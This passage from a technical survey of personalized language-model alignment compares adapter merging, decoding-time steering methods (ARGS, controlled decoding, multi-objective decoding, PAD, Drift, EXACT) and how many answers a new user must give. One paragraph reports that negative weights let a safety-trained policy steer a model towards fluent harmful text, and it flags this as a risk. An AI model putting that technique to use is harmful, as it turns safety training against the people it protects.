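| Merge with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4% | 43.9% | 44.7% | 45.4% | 43.4% | 46.3% |
| DPO trained for each persona | 37.9% | 57.6% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 36.1% | 49.0% |

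Using the comparisons clearly improves on an equal merge of the 29 adapters, but that is a weak baseline, because averaging so many adapters leaves very little of each one's own change. On radiology reports, the method beat the equal merge more often than it beat the base model, which suggests that these personas may have preferred the base model to the equal merge.

The maximum-likelihood version uses the same choice model without the prior, and the personas preferred its outputs on every task. However, its coefficients varied more between samples of 100 comparisons or fewer. The prior makes the coefficients more stable but also pulls them towards the equal merge that the personas disliked. Although the posterior mean is the best estimate of the weights in terms of squared error, it didn't produce the best merge.

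Training a separate model for each persona with DPO also did better on all three tasks with 100 comparisons, by a wide margin on captions. With 500 comparisons, it did worse on radiology and roughly the same on stories. Bayesian pairwise merging avoids that training but loses a lot of quality, particularly on captions.

Shen and colleagues found better evidence of personalization when they had pairs of personas judge outputs from both personas' models. In all six pairs, each persona preferred the model built from its own choices. A general improvement in the merged models couldn't produce this pattern. LoRe's results include no such comparison. In the only human check, one of the researchers judged outputs while following two different persona descriptions.

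The method also estimates the uncertainty in each weight. In simulations that matched its assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. Intervals based on the prior alone contained them about as often and were about as wide, so these comparisons had added little information about individual weights.

*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) is a related method that can use negative coefficients. It trains a policy for each of several preferences and learns a new user's mixture from online feedback. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if every reward is linear in the language model's internal features, a mixture of the policies' adjustments to next-token scores can approximate the user's ideal policy. They acknowledge that their bound on the lost reward doesn't reach zero even when the policies span every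 possible preference. Shen and colleagues adapted this method to their reward scores, and the personas preferred it to Bayesian pairwise merging in five of six comparisons and were evenly split in the other. On captions with 100 comparisons, it won 84% of the time. Part of that lead may come from averaging the adapters differently.

### Averaging adapters

A LoRA adapter stores its change to a matrix as a product $BA$, and there are two ways to average such products. For two adapters in equal proportions, averaging the full changes gives

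$$\tfrac12B_1A_1+\tfrac12B_2A_2,$$

while averaging the factors separately and then multiplying gives

$$\tfrac14\big(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1\big).$$

With two adapters, averaging $A$ and $B$ separately gives each adapter's own product half the weight it has when the products are averaged, and adds two cross terms that no training run optimized. With 29 adapters, each adapter's own product has a weight of 1/841 instead of 1/29. The two methods give the same result if all the adapters have the same $A$ or the same $B$, but separate training generally changes both.

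Shen and colleagues averaged the factors for their own method but the full changes for the adapted version of Spectral Souping. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes a system that combines the full changes of separately trained persona adapters. However, *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) notes that even folding adapters into the model before merging often works poorly, because adapters for different tasks are badly aligned.

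Other systems choose or generate an adapter from a user's data. *MTA* (2025) merges the adapters of a few existing "anchor" users, weighting each one based on how closely that anchor user's past writing resembles the new user's. It needs no comparisons, but it assumes that people who write about similar things want similar responses. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) infers a latent vector from a few of the user's interactions and generates an adapter from it. It trains the inference and the shared adapter space together, so it doesn't have to assume that weights learned for prediction will also work for merging.

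*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to select adapters inside a reward model. It links users to the responses they chose or rejected, and a neural network passes information along these links, so two users can influence each other's representations without having judged the same pair. Based on a user's representation, the reward model adds the top-ranked of eight adapters to a shared one, rather than averaging several.

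For a new user, CoPL averages the representations of existing users, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences match the new user's answers. On a version of UltraFeedback-P with four types of user and 16 answers from each new user, CoPL was 61.6% accurate, compared with 55.7% for a pooled reward model. An unweighted average over the same existing users reached 59.9%, and fitting a representation directly to the new user's answers reached 59.2%.

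Mixing several adapters added little accuracy. Choi and colleagues measured 62.6% accuracy for seen users with the full system. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points when they replaced the mixture with one larger adapter and passed the user's representation to the model as an extra token. It fell by 5.8 points when they learned each user's representation separately, without the connections between users.

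## Decoding-time personalization: steering generation with the model left unchanged

Decoding-time methods use the same model parameters for every user and personalize the output during generation. Some change the scores of candidate next tokens (words or parts of words), and others choose among finished responses. Most aim for the KL-regularized optimum from the background section, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r_u(x,y)/\beta)$. This formula gives the probability of a whole response, but a language model generates one token at a time.

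### What the next token is worth

Let $s$ be the prompt plus the text written so far, and let $z$ be a candidate next token. Adding up the optimal probabilities of every response that continues $s$ with $z$ gives the exact rule for the next token:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\;\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{\,r_u(x,y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,s,z\right].$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model could finish the response after $z$. Choosing a token correctly requires an estimate of how good the finished text is likely to be, which a reward model trained on whole responses doesn't provide. Estimating this by sampling is impractical. A 200-token answer with ten candidates at each position and ten sampled completions per candidate would require generating 20,000 completions.

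### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem by using the reward model to score only complete responses and returning the highest-scoring of N. It works with all the personalized reward models in the earlier sections without modification. UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, also picks from a fixed pool of responses, but it asks the user to compare some of them.

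Best-of-N stays fairly close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.4 for 10 samples and 3.6 for 100. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that best-of-N often achieves a better trade-off between reward and divergence than methods that retrain the model.

The gains shrink quickly as N grows, though. If the rewards of a model's responses follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Best-of-N is also unlikely to return kinds of response the model rarely generates. If 1% of the responses have the humour a user likes, ten samples include one of them only about 10% of the time. This particularly limits personalization, because the users who gain most from it are those whose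 tastes differ from the model's usual output.

### Scoring unfinished responses

Reward-guided decoding adds a reward to the score of each candidate token. A well-known version is Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (ARGS), which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use as one of their test cases. ARGS takes the most probable next tokens, appends each to the text so far, adds a marker that ends the response, and passes the result to an ordinary reward model. It then picks the token with the highest value of

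$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)+\frac1\beta\,r\big([s,z]\big).$$

The reward model therefore scores each fragment as if it were the whole response. This can work when a single token makes the text noticeably better or worse, such as the start of an insult, but it works badly for qualities that depend on text not yet generated. For a user who only wants short answers, all one-token extensions of a fragment have the same length and so the same reward. ARGS therefore can't favour an opening that leads to a short answer over one that leads to a long one.

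Strong guidance can also make responses worse. When Wang, Lin and colleagues increased the weight on the reward in ARGS, with Qwen3 8B as the language model, the average reward went up, but GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the unguided one less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward for each token at a low value prevented this.

### Learned value functions

Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, trains a separate network to predict how the response will turn out. The network estimates a value function, the average reward of the finished response if the unmodified model writes the rest:

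$$V(s,z)=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[r(x,y)\mid s,z\big],\qquad \pi(z\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{V(s,z)/\beta}.$$

One way to train the network that scores partial responses is to have the model write many responses, score each finished one, and teach the network to predict that final score from every partial version. The other way uses the fact that the value of a partial response equals the average value after its next token. The network can then learn from existing responses that the model didn't write.

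If a user's reward is a weighted sum of base functions, $\sum_b w_{u,b}R_b$, the average future reward is $\sum_b w_{u,b}V_b$, where $V_b$ is the value function for $R_b$. A developer could therefore train one value function for each base function and serve a new user by changing only the weights. Mudgal and colleagues combined value functions for several rewards during generation, though not for individual users.

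The rule is approximate because it uses the average reward, while the exact rule uses the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. In the following example, the model is equally likely to write token A or token B, and $\beta=1$.

| Next token | Reward of the finished response | Average reward | Average of $e^r$ | Controlled decoding | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 50% | 39% |
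| B | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 4.19 | 50% | 61% |

The exact rule favours B because later guidance can steer the text towards the reward of 2. Controlled decoding computes its values as if the guidance stopped after the next token. The loss is small here, with controlled decoding scoring 1.22 on reward minus the KL penalty and the exact optimum 1.24. But the exact rule's values are not linear in the user weights, so a developer couldn't simply reweight a few trained networks.

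Mudgal and colleagues also use the value function in a blockwise form of best-of-N. The model writes several versions of the next few tokens, the system keeps the version with the highest value, and the process repeats. This matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples, and the user can start reading after the first block.

### When controlled decoding brings no gain

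The value function is a trained model, and its training can fail. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared ARGS and controlled decoding on two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. The table shows the average reward of the responses. The two language models had different reward models, so rewards can be compared only within the same language model.

| Language model and prompts | Unguided | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
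|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3 8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | No meaningful gain |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | No meaningful gain |

The experiments on Llama covered two reward models, several guidance strengths, other network architectures and twice as much training data. With one reward model, results got worse once the guidance was more than very weak. With the other, the best improvement was 0.06. Larger gains were possible, since ARGS raised the reward by more than two points on the same prompts.

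They suggest that the value function doesn't generalize because Llama's responses to the test prompts differ too much from its responses to the training prompts. ARGS avoids this problem because it applies the reward model directly. The explanation is plausible but untested. A direct check would compare the value function's predictions for unfinished responses with the rewards those responses later received. The experiments used general reward models, but a personalized system with a value function for each base function would face the same risk with each one. High ranking accuracy on finished responses wouldn't rule the problem out.

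Even with an accurate value function, guided decoding can still favor the answers the model already tends to give. In an example from the same paper, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the neutral answer one unit more. With $\beta=1$, the KL-regularized optimum gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. If the model had started at 50%, the same user would get the neutral answer 73% of the time. A single guidance strength for all users therefore works less well for those with unusual tastes.

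Wang, Lin and colleagues respond by exaggerating differences in reward. Responses above a threshold get nearly the maximum reward and those below it get nearly nothing, with a separate threshold for each prompt. In their example, the rewards change from 1 and 2 to 0 and 3, and the neutral answer's share rises to 69%. With only two responses, tripling the guidance strength would have exactly the same effect, so the example doesn't show why the threshold is needed. The experiments are better evidence. At a fixed guidance strength, the reshaped reward raised controlled decoding's average from 3.09 to 3.23 on HH-RLHF and from 3.10 to 3.37 on SHP.

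### Multiplying the probabilities of several models

A developer who already has a policy for each reward needs no value function. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from such policies, as weight merging does, but combine their predictions instead of their parameters. Their method, multi-objective decoding, scores each next token by

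$$\prod_{i}\pi_i(z\mid s)^{w_i},$$

where the weights $w_i$ say how much the user cares about each reward. If one policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, equal weights produce scores of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.3}\approx0.49$ and $\sqrt{0.2\times0.7}\approx0.37$. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.57 and 0.43.

An ordinary average would give 0.55 and 0.45, so the two approaches differ little here. They differ a lot when one policy gives a token almost no probability. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001 average about 0.25, but the product rule gives a score of only about 0.02. The product rule therefore tends to produce text that is reasonably likely under every policy with substantial weight.

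For whole responses, this product is the exact KL-regularized optimum, as the section on low-rank reward models showed. For single tokens it is an approximation. The exact formula multiplies the policies' probabilities for a complete response and normalizes once, over all responses. Sampling token by token normalizes at every position, dividing by

$$c(s)=\sum_z\prod_i\pi_i(z\mid s)^{w_i}\;\le\;1.$$

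This divisor equals 1 where the policies agree and shrinks as they disagree more. Dividing by it at each step gives too much probability to text on which they disagree. In an example with equal weights, a response has two tokens, and both policies give each possible first token, A or B, a probability of 50%.

| First token | Policy 1's second token | Policy 2's second token | $c$ after the first token | Token-by-token sampling | Exact optimum |
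|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| B | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.6 | 50% | 37.5% |

Every continuation after B has low probability under one of the policies. The exact optimum accounts for this and avoids B, while the token-level rule is based only on the first token.

Shi and colleagues take the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling, so the divisor doesn't affect any single choice. But greedy selection doesn't look ahead either. If both policies gave B a probability of 52%, it would choose B and produce a response scoring $0.52\times0.3\approx0.16$, although the best response starting with A scores $0.48\times0.5=0.24$. Shi and colleagues list possible losses from token-level decoding as one of the method's limitations.

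In tests with Llama 2 7B, multi-objective decoding gave better trade-offs than weight merging for each pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Training a new model for each weighting still did better on harmlessness and humour. The policies need to share a tokenizer but, unlike merged models, can differ in size. The researchers combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models.

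The method also works with negative weights. With weights of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, it produced fluent harmful text, while the merged model repeated a single word. Negative weights could be useful for a reward model such as PReF, whose user weights can have either sign. But they also allow a policy trained to be safe to be used to steer another model towards harm, so a developer should keep safety out of the rewards that users can adjust.

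Like weight merging in its original form, multi-objective decoding learns nothing from a user's choices, so its weights have to come from elsewhere.

### PAD: values from a trained policy

PAD, short for personalized alignment at decoding-time, obtains next-token values without training a value function. Rearranging the exact rule for the next token gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid s,z\right]-\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\right].$$

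The last term is the same for every candidate token. So if DPO has trained a policy well, the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's ranks the tokens by the future reward that exact sampling requires. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to steer a different, frozen language model.

The input is a preference in words, such as "expert and comprehensive". A trained network turns it into a weight vector $w_p$, and the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in a low-rank reward model. At each step, PAD takes the ten most probable tokens from the frozen model and picks the one with the highest

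$$\log\pi_{\text{LM}}(z\mid s)+c\;w_p\cdot\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(z\mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}.$$

The second logarithm is a vector with one entry per feature, and $c$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose there is a single feature and both weights equal 1. The frozen model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Relative to its reference, the trained policy halves the probability of the first token and doubles that of the second. The scores are then $\log 0.3$ and $\log 0.8$, so PAD picks the second token.

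PAD's derivation has a gap where it combines features. The average future reward is linear in the weights if the policy that finishes the response is fixed. PAD uses the values of the optimal policy, which changes with the weights, so the weighted sum is an approximation. The values were also correct for the reference model, and the frozen model may continue the text differently.

PAD needs no examples from the user, but training it takes about 225,000 comparisons, each labelled with the preference it expresses. Its developers tested it on Llama 3 8B with preferences for helpful, harmless and humorous responses. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses to the unguided model's.

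| Method | P-Soups prompts, one preference at a time | P-Soups prompts, all three | HelpSteer2 prompts, one at a time | HelpSteer2 prompts, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference written in the prompt | 78% | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| Multi-objective decoding | – | 74% | – | 59% |
| PAD | 84% | 78% | 80% | 69% |

PAD performs best, but writing the preference in the prompt achieves most of the gain. The base model had only basic instruction training, and PAD's advantage over prompting might be even smaller with models that follow instructions better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested preferences absent from the training data, such as creativity, and PAD again outperformed prompting.

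PAD's token-level guidance raised humour scores much more than best-of-10 did. The unguided model scored −0.92, best-of-10 scored −0.78 and PAD scored 0.82. The model's own responses were rarely funny, so choosing among ten of them changed little. On harmlessness, best-of-10 scored slightly higher than PAD, at 1.09 against 1.03.

For personalization, PAD's largest limitation is that it relies on stated preferences and can't use a record of someone's choices directly.

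### Drift: signals from prompted models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, do start from a user's choices. They use about 40 attributes, such as concise, emotional and old-fashioned, and a small language model measures how strongly a response shows each one. The small model computes the response's probability twice, once with a neutral instruction $s_0$ ("You are an AI assistant") and once with an instruction $s_i$ that names the attribute:

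$$a_i(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x,s_i)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x,s_0)}.$$

A response gets a positive score for emotion if it becomes more probable when the instruction asks for an emotional assistant. Scoring this way requires no training, and a developer can add an attribute by writing one more instruction.

To find the user's weights, Drift adds up the differences between chosen and rejected responses and scales the result to length one:

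$$d_i=\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[a_i(x,y_w)-a_i(x,y_l)\big],\qquad p=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

If the total is 3 for concise and −4 for formal, the weights are 0.6 and −0.8. During generation, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights and adds their effects to the large model's logits, the scores from which it computes token probabilities:

$$h(z)=h_{\text{LLM}}(z)+\frac1\beta\sum_i p_i\big[h_i(z)-h_0(z)\big].$$

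$h_i$ and $h_0$ are the small model's logits with and without attribute $i$ in the prompt. Each attribute score splits into one term per token, so Drift needs no value function. If there is only one attribute, $p_i/\beta=1$, and the small model is also the model being steered, Drift is equivalent to writing the attribute in the prompt. With several attributes, it multiplies probabilities token by token, as multi-objective decoding does, and has the same weakness.

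Adding up differences is robust with few comparisons, but it ignores correlations between attributes. Direct responses tend to be concise, so a user who cares only about directness also gets a positive weight for conciseness. A regression could separate the two. Kim and colleagues tried logistic regression and found it unstable, but they labelled every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, which discards the information about which responses were compared with each other. Their result therefore doesn't apply to PReF, which runs its regression on differences between responses.

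Drift was tested on simulated users, with GPT-4 making choices as different personas, and on six PRISM participants who had each judged more than 50 pairs. On the simulated users, Drift predicted choices better with 50 comparisons than a separately trained reward model did with 500. On PRISM, with 40 comparisons, Drift's accuracy was well above chance, while the trained reward models were close to chance.

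In the generation experiments, each simulated user supplied 100 comparisons. The table shows how often a judge preferred the personalized response to the unmodified model's, given as a range across two language models and two judges.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a personal reward model | 45–48% |
| ARGS | 50–51% |
| DPO | 51–53% |
| Best-of-10 | 52–54% |
| Drift | 61–63% |

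ARGS and best-of-10 used personal reward models trained on only 100 comparisons, so their poor results mostly reflect poor rewards, not the decoding methods. Running best-of-10 with Drift's attribute scores would show whether changing the logits is better than choosing among finished responses. Drift's results show that a fixed list of attributes makes much better use of 100 comparisons than training a reward model from scratch. Both judges worked from the simulated personas, so the win rates don't show that real people prefer the text.

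### EXACT: attributes chosen for each prompt

PReF, LoRe and Drift all give a user one set of weights for every prompt. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) argue that this is wrong because a user's preferences vary with the prompt, and they propose a two-stage method.

1. For each of the user's past comparisons, EXACT picks three attributes from a list of 42. It adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most increases $\log\pi(y_w\mid x,A)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x,A)$, where $A$ is the set of attributes written after the prompt.
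2. When the user sends a new prompt, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt, copies its three attributes into the new one, and lets the model answer as usual.

Choosing the attributes one at a time takes 123 evaluations per comparison, instead of 11,480 for trying every set of three, and it reached 90–97% of the best possible score. Generation is unchanged except for the attributes in the prompt.

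Yu and colleagues tested EXACT on real choices from PRISM and TL;DR, in three runs of ten users each. Each PRISM user supplied about 16 comparisons and had about four held out for testing. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | PRISM, Llama 3.1 8B | PRISM, Gemma 2 9B | PRISM, Qwen 2.5 7B | TL;DR, Llama 3.1 8B | TL;DR, Gemma 2 9B | TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 7B |
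|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's past choices in the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Personal reward model | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
| Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

EXACT did best in five of the six columns. In the generation test on TL;DR, Gemini 3 Flash judged responses using each user's past choices. It chose EXACT's responses over those of the unpersonalized model 72–78% of the time, compared with 66–69% for Drift's.

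The accuracy figures are less precise than the reported standard deviations imply. For EXACT on PRISM, these are all below one point. But each run drew a new sample of users and had about 40 test pairs, so chance alone should make results vary by around seven points between runs. Something other than independent sampling must explain the small deviations.

### Do a person's tastes change with the topic?

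Yu and colleagues tested the value of matching prompts by comparing EXACT with a version that uses one set of attributes for all of a user's prompts. With the single set, accuracy on TL;DR fell from 65.1% to 57.4% for Llama, from 66.0% to 57.2% for Gemma and from 60.8% to 54.2% for Qwen. (The paper's main results give 60.3% for the full Qwen version.) The single set is a weak baseline because it has only three attributes, all weighted equally. But Drift, which weights its attributes using all of the user's choices, scored only about one point higher than the single set.

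This is evidence against one fixed vector of attribute weights. It is less clearly evidence that personal tastes change with the topic, because some requests call for a certain style no matter who asks. Nearly everyone wants a recipe in steps and a condolence letter in sentences. The base functions of a low-rank reward model can capture these shared preferences, so fixed user weights fail only if the differences between users change with the topic in a way those functions miss. This could happen if, for example, Ana wants shorter answers than Ben about software but longer ones about health.

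As with LoRe, a test with another user's data would distinguish the two explanations. If attributes from that user's most similar prompt worked equally well, the gain would not come from personalization.

The paper's individual cases don't settle the question either. One person preferred a longer summary of a post about a relationship and a shorter summary of a post about a father's visit. Another user's test prompts matched only two past prompts, which had different attribute sets. But EXACT fits each set to a single choice. Because the responses differ and people choose inconsistently, the sets would differ even for someone with constant tastes.

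The paper also proves that looking up the right topic beats averaging over all topics, but the theorem is about estimating the centre of each topic's prompt embeddings, not the user's preference. It shows that prompts about cooking lie closer to the average cooking prompt than to the average of all prompts, but it does not show whether tastes differ between topics.

Even if a user's tastes vary by topic, estimating them separately for each topic has a drawback. Suppose a user answers 16 questions, four on each of four topics, and each answer measures the user's taste on that topic with an error variance of 4. Let $v$ be the variance of the user's taste across topics.

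| Estimate of the taste for one topic | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 answers | $0.25+0.75v$ |
| Average of the four answers on that topic | 1 |
| One answer on that topic | 4 |

Averaging everything is best unless $v$ exceeds 1, and relying on one answer beats averaging only if $v$ exceeds 5. EXACT relies on one past comparison, yet it did much better than the fixed alternatives. Either tastes vary widely between topics, or the retrieved attributes mostly describe what the request needs. The second explanation seems more likely, because one choice reveals little about a person.

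A compromise would be to start from the user's overall weights and adjust them for a topic only as evidence accumulates. With a reward basis, each topic would use the overall weights plus a small correction, and a penalty would keep the corrections near zero.

### Computing cost at generation time

Decoding-time correction adds computation to every response, whereas training is a one-time expense. The table lists what each method runs to produce one token of the final response, along with the overhead researchers measured.

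| Method | Work per token | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | Ten steps of the language model | 1,250 seconds, against 120 unguided |
| ARGS | One step of the language model, plus a reward-model score for each candidate | 30 seconds per response with 10 candidates, 55 with 20 |
| Controlled decoding | One step each of the language model and the value function | – |
| Multi-objective decoding | One step of each fine-tuned policy | – |
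| PAD | One step each of the frozen model, the trained policy and its reference | 256 seconds, against 120 unguided; memory rises from 17 to 34 gigabytes |
| Drift, seven attributes | One step of the language model and eight of the small model | – |
| EXACT | One step of the language model | Finding the attributes takes 5.3% of the total time |

The figures for best-of-10 and PAD come from the same test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, so they are directly comparable. Wang, Lin and colleagues timed ARGS and found that it took nearly twice as long when the number of candidates doubled, because the reward model has to score each one.

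For Drift, Kim and colleagues give only a formula. If the computation for a step is proportional to the number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter helper takes about twice as much computation as the large model alone, because the helper runs once for each of the seven attributes and once for the neutral instruction. The helper's steps can run in parallel, so the user needn't wait twice as long. By the same estimate, best-of-10 takes about 11 times as much computation as the large model alone. Its ten responses can also be generated in parallel, but the user sees nothing until all are finished.

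Access to the model matters as much as speed. ARGS, controlled decoding, multi-objective decoding, PAD and Drift all change how each token is chosen, so they need the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully expose. Multi-objective decoding and Drift also require models that share a tokenizer. Best-of-N needs only finished text. EXACT needs probabilities to analyse past choices, but this analysis could be done with an open model and the attributes then added as text to a closed model's prompt.

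## How many answers a new user must give

Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF can personalize a language model with ten answers from a new user. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe gains ten points on PRISM with fewer than four answers. Neither count includes the comparisons that other people made beforehand to train the shared reward functions.

### Three meanings of "sample-efficient"

A method can reduce the number of answers it needs from each new user, the number of comparisons it needs from each training user, or the total data used to train its shared parts. Only the first matters to a new user, while the other two matter to a company paying annotators. On PersonalLLM, LoRe needs nine answers from a new user, but its 1,000 training users supplied 45 comparisons each, or 45,000 in total. On TL;DR, it needs 50 answers from a new user, but only 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons to train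 the shared part. Neither total includes the pooled data used to train the frozen reward model that supplies LoRe's embeddings.

Personalization can also increase the amount of training data needed. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a trained reward model. They show that if all users have the same preferences, letting the model distinguish between them generally makes the bound worse, because more data is then needed to rule out differences that don't exist.

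Unlabelled data complicate the count further. *PerSPL* gives its method and the supervised competitors the same labelled comparisons, but also trains its method on responses with no preference labels or user identities. The method may therefore reach a given accuracy with fewer labels but no less data.

### What ten answers can determine

Suppose a user has six weights, as in PReF's model for PRISM, and each question presents two responses whose base scores differ by a random vector $\Delta$ of length one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer carries the most information when both responses are equally likely to win. It then adds $\tfrac14\Delta\Delta^\top$ to the Fisher information, which measures how tightly the data determine the weights. A random vector of length one has an average squared entry of $1/6$, so each answer adds $1/24$ per weight, and after $n$ answers the standard error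 is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{24}{n}}.$$

For scale, a user whose six weights form a vector of length 3 has a typical weight of about 1.2. The last column shows roughly how often the estimated weights would rank a random pair in the same order as this user's true reward.

| Answers | Standard error of each weight | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 77% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 84% |
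| 100 | 0.5 | 88% |

After ten answers, the error in each weight is larger than the typical weight. The estimate points in roughly the right direction, which is enough to beat guessing, but the individual weights are still very uncertain. The table is also somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the questions cover all six directions evenly and that no answer is predictable in advance.

Six weights can often fit ten answers perfectly even if the answers don't reflect the user's preferences. If a user answered at random, there would be a 75% chance that some set of weights fitted all ten answers. With 20 answers, the chance falls to 3%.

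Regularization therefore strongly affects the estimate. An L2 penalty has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. If the prior variance of each weight is 1.5, which suits this user, the prior contributes as much information as 16 answers. That is more than the user's own ten answers contribute, and it is still 14% of the total information after 100 answers.

A prior centred on zero limits the size of the weights and keeps them near zero in directions the questions missed. Centring the prior on the average user instead adds information about what people usually like, which may help more than the ten answers if the new user has ordinary tastes.

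### PReF: asking where the estimate is least certain

The questions themselves can also be better or worse. PReF looks for the pair of responses whose predicted reward gap could be furthest from the truth. If $\hat w$ is the current estimate and $C$ is a confidence set, a region that contains the true weights with high probability, the uncertainty about a pair is

$$U(\Delta)=\max_{w\in C}\,\lvert (w-\hat w)\cdot\Delta\rvert.$$

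The tightest known confidence set for logistic regression makes this hard to compute. It measures the distance from $\hat w$ to each candidate $w$ with a matrix that itself depends on $w$, so finding the maximum would mean checking every candidate. Shenfeld and colleagues use a looser set in which the matrix is always the one at the current estimate:

$$H=\sum_{s}\sigma'(\hat w\cdot\Delta_s)\,\Delta_s\Delta_s^\top+\beta I,\qquad \sigma'(g)=\sigma(g)\big(1-\sigma(g)\big).$$

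$H$ is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the penalized loss. It adds up what the earlier answers revealed in each direction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the L2 penalty. The looser set is an ellipsoid, for which the maximum has a simple formula:

$$U(\Delta)=\zeta\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta}.$$

The factor $\zeta$ is the same for every pair, so PReF can ignore it and ask about the pair with the largest square root.

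For example, suppose there are two base functions, $\beta=0.1$, and the user has answered one question, about a pair of responses that differed by $(1,0)$ and looked equally likely to be chosen. $H$ then has 0.35 and 0.1 on its diagonal. Another pair differing by $(1,0)$ scores 1.7, while one differing by $(0,1)$ scores 3.2, so PReF asks about the second function next.

The radius $\zeta$ of the looser set contains a factor of $e^d$ for $d$ weights, which is about 400 for six, and the proof in the appendix gives an even larger factor that grows with the number of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the size of the radius doesn't affect which question PReF selects. But with a radius this large, a developer can't use the theory to decide when to stop asking questions.

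The rule also ignores how predictable the new answer is. Doubling the difference between two responses doubles their score, so PReF tends to select pairs that differ greatly, even when the user's choice is already obvious. If the predicted reward gap is 3, the answer carries 18% of the information of a 50/50 choice with the same $\Delta$. Multiplying $\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta$ by $\sigma'(\hat w\cdot\Delta)$ would correct for this.

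In PReF's test, 15 selected questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones, a reduction of about 2.7 times. Part of that reduction comes from covering the directions evenly. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, 15 evenly spread questions are about as informative as 22 random ones in the six-weight example. The rest presumably comes from choosing pairs with larger feature differences. PReF assumes ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, so one surprising answer shifts the estimate without ruling anything out.

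### VPL: asking what separates users

VPL chooses the set of questions whose answers $y$ are expected to reduce uncertainty about the latent variable $z$ the most. This expected reduction is the mutual information between $y$ and $z$.

In the earlier example, one type of user chooses the short answer 90% of the time and the other 10%. Observing one such choice provides 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify a user's type. If both types are equally likely to choose either answer, the choice provides no information about type, even though it is as unpredictable as possible. Choosing questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would therefore waste some of them on questions like this.

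Poddar and colleagues sample many sets of two to eight questions and run every combination of answers through the encoder (256 combinations for eight questions). They assume that all combinations are equally likely, which gives a simple formula. This assumption is risky because a question that everybody answers the same way could look informative if the answer nobody gives would greatly change the encoder's output.

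A fixed questionnaire is chosen once, after training, and given to every new user. PReF instead picks each question based on the user's previous answers. A fixed questionnaire is easier to deploy, but it doesn't allow follow-up questions after an unusual answer.

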